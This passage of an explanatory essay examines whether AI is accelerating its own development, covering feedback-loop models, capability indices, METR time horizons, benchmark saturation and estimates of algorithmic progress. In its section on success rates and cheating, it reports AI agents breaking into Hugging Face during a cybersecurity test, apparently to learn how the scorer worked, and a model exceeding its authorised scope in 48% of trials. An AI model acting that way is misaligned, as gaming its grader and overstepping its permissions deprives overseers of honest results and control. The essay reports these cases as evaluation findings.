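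Parallel researchers can duplicate each other's work or wait for the same result, which makes λ less than 1. This changes the speed of growth even when r stays the same, because each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, the model reaches infinity after about 27 months if λ is 1 and after about 53 months if λ is 0.5. So a forecaster who knows only that r is above 1 can't tell whether an acceleration would take two years or more than four.

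Efficiency gains may also fail to make AI much better at research. Cunningham and colleagues add two factors to the condition for acceleration: the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and the percentage by which effective research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The loop accelerates only if r multiplied by both factors exceeds 1. If each factor were 0.7, r would have to be greater than 2. By their rough calculation, today's loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

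The type of efficiency also matters. Running more copies of an AI researcher on the same hardware requires software that uses less compute to run, but many estimates of progress measure how much compute developers need to train a model. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this mismatch in the image recognition data they use. They argue that developers can use the compute saved in training to build larger and more capable models, but this again raises the question of how much the extra capability helps with research.

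Even an accelerating loop may improve only a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, which is enough to keep the loop going, but improves much less at work that matters to the wider economy. Conversely, better scores on general benchmarks may not help with the research tasks that hold AI development back, which is a reason for caution about those benchmarks.

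Other omissions lead the model to underestimate acceleration. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so overall progress could accelerate even if progress from software alone would fizzle. Companies also learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, two companies could each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Progress at either company would fizzle alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate of r from inside a single company could miss this effect.

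### More copies or better researchers

The strangest assumption is that a better AI researcher is equivalent to more of the old ones. This is reasonable when new software does the same work with half the computation, because the hardware can then run twice as many copies. But much of AI progress consists of systems doing things earlier ones couldn't. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as one doubling if it raises the total output of AI thinking as much as doubling efficiency would.

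Critics reply that for some discoveries no such number exists. A thousand average physicists working for a month might not produce what one exceptional physicist does, and a far more capable AI system could make discoveries that no number of people could. Someone who had memorised and understood the entire internet would approach problems differently from any human team, and might find many easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. Each new system more capable than all before it could find more of these. If so, past data on how quickly ideas get harder for human researchers to find would be a poor guide to what these systems could do.

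Modellers who defend the assumption agree that greater ability will probably matter more than greater numbers. They respond by comparing the two in small steps. Suppose that either raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) or tripling their number would make progress 1.5 times as fast. The model then multiplies the speed by 1.5 again for each further standard deviation. A tenfold speed-up takes between five and six of these steps, which the model represents as about 500 times as many researchers.

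Most of the "copies" in the model stand for extra ability, not extra researchers. The model exaggerates the value of extra copies by assuming that adding more always helps, but its defenders hope that this error and the error of treating ability as a number of researchers roughly cancel out. They don't have to believe that 500 times as many ordinary researchers would work ten times as fast.

This answers the claim that the comparison is impossible in principle, but it depends on each step in ability being worth as much as the last, even far beyond the human range, where there are no data. The model will underestimate the acceleration if very capable systems keep making discoveries that were out of reach before, and overestimate it if research depends mainly on waiting for experiments, because extra ability will then be worth less.

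How much faster AI researchers become with more training compute is uncertain, even within the range of human ability. One modeller assumed that ten times the effective training compute would make them four times as fast through better ability alone. He then got a factor of only about 2.2 when he checked this against a survey of researchers at AI companies and an estimate of the compute that separates weaker from stronger human experts.

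## Trends in measured capability

If AI is speeding up its own development, capability should rise faster and faster. Detecting this requires a measure that can compare models across years of progress. No single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) can do this. On a hard benchmark, weak models get almost nothing right and strong ones almost everything, so the scores distinguish only the models in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon does so by using tasks of very different lengths.

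### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The method relies on models that have taken several benchmarks. If some models took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and others took the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark puts them all on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) gives an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

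The scale has no natural zero or unit, so WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts close scores for them on WinoGrande, 83% and 93%, but scores of 26% and 50% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65.

The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so the rate of improvement is about 13 index points a year, with an interval of about 11 to 16.

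Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8 on its capability index, and o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, a score of 166. Scores therefore rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and have risen by about 15 a year since. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch AI's version by 14 a year since late 2024. These two rates cover different periods, and the difference between them is small enough that it may not mean much.

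A single number also hides differences between models. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Changing the mix of benchmarks could therefore change which company leads and how fast the index rises.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that going from 130 to 140 on the index may not be as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160. The index is unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is the same difference in temperature everywhere, so a straight line on the index shows steady progress only in the index's own units.

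### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's unit is easier to picture. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

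The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these later values, which it took from METR's data in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
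| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable.

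METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17 a year (2^(365/89)), compared with 3.6 for doubling every 196 days. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

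These yearly factors differ a lot because small differences in doubling time compound. Other estimates give doubling times longer than 89 days. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with their capability score. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. They used METR's horizons to fit the conversion, so this estimate doesn't independently confirm METR's trend.

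### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The faster growth since 2024 could be a lasting change or a chance run of strong releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning progress at a constant rate. Another allowed one change of slope. A third used one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and a separate line for other models. The other five curved smoothly upwards. The most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, as the growth equation does when r is above 1.

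A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even when it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the earlier data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four different ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress.

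Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated, all except WeirdML. For those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

For each measure, however, several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. The test can't rule out either a single step up to a faster but steady pace or a feedback loop that keeps accelerating, and the two have very different consequences. The ECI has risen by a roughly constant 14 to 15 points a year since late 2024, which fits a single step better. But two years is a short record, and an acceleration that began in the last few months would barely show in it.

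The cause is also uncertain. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also increased reinforcement learning and used more computation on each answer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes much of the progress in 2025 to reasoning and says it came largely without bigger training runs. Yet Epoch AI dates the faster ECI trend to early 2024, as Todd notes, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, later that year. That date is imprecise because only a few models set records, but reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration.

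*METR Time Horizons* suggests why the faster pace might not last. Reinforcement learning initially used a small share of training compute, so developers could increase that share very quickly. Once the share is large, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.

The acceleration may not have appeared in WeirdML because the benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions which developers haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, found that a single curve fits the data from June 2023 to February 2026, with time horizons doubling about every five months. A language model estimated how long people would take on the tasks, so the length of the horizons is less certain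 than their growth.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Measuring task difficulty by human time can also distort an acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. From GPT-4 to o1, leading models covered most of that easier range. If Fithian is right, growth in the horizon exaggerates progress in those years, and the later speed-up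 was larger than it appears on METR's chart.

### How long hard benchmarks last

New benchmarks now quickly become too easy. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

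Those percentages come from different sets of problems because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections matter when two models have similar scores, but they can explain only a small part of a rise this large.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for Astra in September. Astra's result used the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers.

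On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point gap shows how much the surrounding software can affect a score, but it isn't progress over time, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Even the rise to 62.7% took only six months. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the foundation's Greg Kamradt calls Astra a "meaningful step change", including in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments.

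The S-shaped curve accounts for some of this suddenness. In the ECI formula, raising a score from 0.3% to 5% takes half as much extra capability as raising it from 5% to 95%. Successive models can therefore improve considerably while their scores stay close to zero. Ho and colleagues also warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

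Record scores also don't reflect falling costs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It scored only 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, because otherwise the upper end of the fitted curve is poorly constrained. The longest task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes people about 30 hours, and few tasks are close to that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR more often had to guess the human time for long tasks instead of measuring it.

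The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The upper end is 11 times the lower, or 3.5 doublings, which would take 14 months if horizons doubled every four months. The horizon appears to have more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in under three months, but the two models' intervals overlap.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks remain difficult for models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake that had made recent models' time horizons too long. Fixing it shortened some of those horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. At a four-month doubling time, 20% is about five weeks of progress, so the fix hardly changes the long-run trend.

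The trend is generally more reliable than the horizons, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were consistently slower or faster than typical by the usual difference between individuals, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts made horizons 28% to 47% longer. The trend could still be wrong if METR used better people for harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would be too short and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it did.

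Changing the tasks makes it harder to compare old and new models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a further update. It includes tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, so the earlier growth didn't come simply from tasks that had become too easy.

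### Success rates and cheating

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low a standard, since models still fail many of METR's tasks when the required rate is 80%, and more when it is 95%.

The table above supports him. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates, because the two horizons had previously risen together. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Extending the curve of success against task length to 95% gives a horizon of only about 5 minutes. That figure is very rough, because it falls in the range where Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

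The 80% horizon has also grown quickly. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it reached about 4 hours with Mythos Preview, more than three times the value for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Todd's earlier prediction of about 6 hours, converted from Anthropic's benchmark scores, was too high.

Cheating can make any of these success rates misleading. If a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, the evaluator has to notice and decide how to count the attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and METR's investigation that August concluded that the break-in seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI later built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards,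 and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one company's test.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

Developers also train models for the abilities that benchmarks measure. Bengio and colleagues warn that the resulting gains don't always carry over to real use. Even when developers don't deliberately train for a test, reinforcement learning favours tasks that a program can score, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks.

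In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR's original paper had already reported that models performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

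The November update tested some work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two kinds of task, but they suggest the exponential trend in programming doesn't extend to all research work.

Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of AI use inside companies. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons converted from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Even a full tenfold difference would leave the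 converted horizons three to four times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, which a constant difference in human speed can't explain.

### Unreleased models

Public series also lag behind what companies have already built. METR's tracker covers only public models, and METR sometimes skips a release or takes months to measure it. When Metavert consulted the tracker on 6 October 2026, its last logged update was from 8 May.

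A constant release delay wouldn't affect the measured rate. If companies always released models four months after finishing them, the public ECI would be about 5 points too low, but it would rise at the right speed. The measured rate would be too low if delays were getting longer, or if progress inside companies had recently accelerated, because the first models to show the acceleration wouldn't have been released yet.

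Estimates of Anthropic's recent progress depend on whether unreleased models are counted. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw scores for three internal models that were higher than any public model's. Infobae reports that including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's own index from 1.7 to 1.9 times. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

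If a chart plots older models by release date and new internal models by test date, only the newest points leave out the usual delay between testing and release. The end of the trend then looks steeper even if the company has been improving its models at a constant rate.

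## Estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress from past models

Developers have raised benchmark scores both by using more training compute and by using it more efficiently. Which contributed more matters because extra compute requires money and new chips, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to come from better methods alone.

### Growth in training compute

Growth in training compute is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. This is a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 850 times as much as Chinchilla's.

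Part of this growth came from training for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, the time developers spend training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. The remaining factor of about 3.6 a year (5/1.4) came from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. How long this growth can continue depends on chips, power and money.

A new model doesn't always use more training compute than the last one. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks. On the capability scale behind the ECI, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, or about a year's progress at the usual rate. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, so a bigger run isn't always worth its cost.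 A smaller final run doesn't mean that a company uses less compute overall, because most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development.

### Crediting the remainder to better methods

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and credit the rest to better methods. That remainder also includes the effects of anything else that raises scores, including better data, help from larger models and training on the tests themselves.

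The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold performance fixed and compare how much compute older and newer methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 image recognition models and found that newer methods could match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports this as efficiency doubling every 16 months, but warns that such results depend heavily on the performance level chosen.

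In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a threefold gain each year. The compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, a gain of about 250,000-fold each year, which is not credible. Early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach 88%, so nearly all the improvement at that level counts as algorithmic.

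### The 2024 estimate of 3 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided picking one level by fitting a formula to all their data at once. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then put time into Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law by replacing N (parameters) and D (training tokens) with "effective" amounts:

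N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a base year. The rates n and d are how fast effective parameters and effective data grow each year when the actual amounts stay the same. A later model therefore counts as having more parameters and training data than it really has. The estimates of n and d are the values that best fit the actual losses. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

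Better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting results for models left out of the fit. Some rejected versions predicted almost as well, even though they let better methods change the exponents, which would make the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress reports that an update to the data widened the interval to a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year and left the central estimate unchanged.

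The formula assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The essay, by a co-author of the study, calls this "clearly false" and reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the result in either direction. True progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

The 2024 estimate also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, included some of it by measuring progress with METR's time horizons instead of text prediction. They first estimated how much a 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same. They divided the horizon's growth rate by this number to get the growth of effective compute, then subtracted the growth of actual compute to get the gain from better methods, a factor of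 about 3.5 a year. This agrees with the 2024 figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the first step relied on only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

### The Rosetta Stone estimate of 6 times a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the capability scale, also contains an efficiency estimate. Ho and colleagues used this formula:

C = k ln F + b

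C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, the slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family. Developers train these models with the same methods and data, so b should be the same for all of them. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

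Subtracting k ln F from each frontier model's capability leaves b, which rose by 0.297 units a year. To match one year of that gain through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold each year, it would add another 0.27 units a year. On these figures, compute and methods contributed about equally, and their combined contribution is close to the frontier's advance of 0.55 units a year.

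Because k appears in an exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect on the estimate. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20×. When k is lower, compute accounts for less of the improvement, so more is attributed to methods, and each unit of improvement is also equivalent to more compute. The 95% intervals for the three families range from 1× to 50× a year. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to exclude it.

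They also tried other methods on similar data:

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the LLaMA families, trend in the most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| k from the LLaMA families, trend in the models with the highest b | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, trend in the most capable models | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, trend in the models with the highest b | 3.5 times | 2.6 to 4.8 |
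| Regression of capability on compute and release date | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 times | 2 to 400 |

The two estimates that use k from all models have the narrowest ranges, but both estimates are probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all the models overstates how much compute helps. The ranges are narrow because the fit uses more models, and they don't account for this bias.

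### A rate from two models

Direct comparison is the easiest method to follow. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, partly because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. If the two models count as equally capable, the yearly gain in efficiency is

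10^(12/7.5) = 10^1.6 ≈ 40 times

The true figure for this pair is higher, since the newer model was better and not just equal.

The same arithmetic can give an absurd rate when it compares models that different companies released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year. The fivefold difference came from the two companies having different methods, not from a month of progress at OpenAI.

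A longer gap between the models makes this error smaller. GPT-3 (2020) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's essay uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

### MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times

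The highest of the well-known estimates combines many direct comparisons. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and takes their capability from an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. The author, Scher, set a threshold at every fifth point of the index. For each one, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute over time.

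The slopes ranged from 2 times a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000 times a year at a score of 45, with a median of 16 times. Scher preferred an average that gave more weight to thresholds with more data, which came to 57 times a year, and he rounded it to 60. Without the slope at 45, the same weights give about 25 times a year.

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass the threshold of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less estimated compute, much as GPT-5 did after Grok 4. A commenter on Scher's full post objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were inefficient models whose developers had used extra compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 times but the median stayed at 16 times, and the commenter withdrew the claim that these two models drove the result.

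Because the method always selects the model with the lowest compute, it also selects models whose compute was underestimated, a problem that is harder to remove. An early version of the analysis estimated progress at about 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database. Scher corrected the ones he found, but any smaller errors in the same direction would still make progress look too fast.

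Combining the calculation with other studies, Scher estimates the rate at about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He and his critic made similar forecasts of the least compute needed to match the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Scher's central figure was a twentieth of the original amount, and the critic's was about a thirteenth.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

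Scher measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after some model has first reached it. A forecast of the best models instead requires an estimate of how much new methods improve the model a developer can train with a given large amount of compute.

Companies that are catching up have several advantages. The first company to reach a level shows everyone else that it is possible, and some of its methods usually leak out or appear in papers. Followers can also use the leading model's answers as training data, or train a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. An early example was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. Counting this as a 33-fold gain in efficiency would leave out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't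 have existed. Together, the two models took 103% of BERT's compute.

Distillation also can't advance the frontier in the same way. If the largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation may let developers match it with a much smaller run, but it doesn't give them a way to train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main Rosetta Stone estimate. Scher objects that developers will always have existing models to learn from, so he sees no reason to exclude distilled models when estimating catch-up. He also notes that companies often don't disclose which models they distilled. Including known distilled models only lowered the estimate from 6 to 5 times a year, but undisclosed distillation could affect both numbers.

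So the figures of 3 and 60 don't directly contradict each other. The figure of 60 is more relevant to how soon a smaller company or a criminal could afford to train what only a leading company can train now. It is probably much too high as an estimate of how fast the frontier advances.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Based on all these estimates, the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, including progress after pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If compute grows 5-fold a year, methods account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute (in doublings) if efficiency triples each year, and about 60%, more than compute, if it grows 10-fold. Using 10 instead of 3 also roughly doubles any estimate of r, the returns to research, that was based on 3.

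If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 does have a more efficient design, but the two models' algorithms still look fairly similar, which is hard to reconcile with so large a gain.

The essay suggests that better data accounts for much of the gap, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. Models of GPT-2's generation were trained on barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite their data, generate more of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

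If this is right, past efficiency gains came partly from rising budgets and partly from new ideas. But the evidence is indirect. Some studies tried to exclude models that learned from other models and still found rapid progress. The 2024 study found that most of the gain came from using data more efficiently, but its intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the finding. Another possible explanation is that a few older inventions help more as models get larger, as training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate.

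### The falling price of a fixed capability

Prices give a second way to measure progress, which doesn't require estimates of training compute. The usual method is to find the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date and measure how fast that price falls.

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall depend on whether the price is per token or per completed benchmark. AI companies charge by the token, and Scher calculated that this price fell by a factor of 82 a year using his weights, or 37 at the median threshold. He also cites an OpenAI post that gives a factor of 40 a year as a reasonable estimate, and Epoch AI figures of 9, 40 and 900 a year for three levels of capability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) instead measured the price of completing a benchmark, which fell by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year.

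The results differ because newer models generate more tokens. The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs, and reasoning models may produce thousands of tokens before they answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold while the number of tokens rises fivefold, the price of the task falls only 8-fold. Of the two Qwen models above, the newer one costs about the same per token but uses many more tokens, so it is more expensive to use, even though it took a tenth of the compute to train. Price per task is therefore a better measure of what AI costs to use.

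The price per task also falls when chips get cheaper and when competition makes companies cut their profit margins, so it doesn't measure better methods alone. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which any company can run for customers, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This left a roughly threefold improvement per year.

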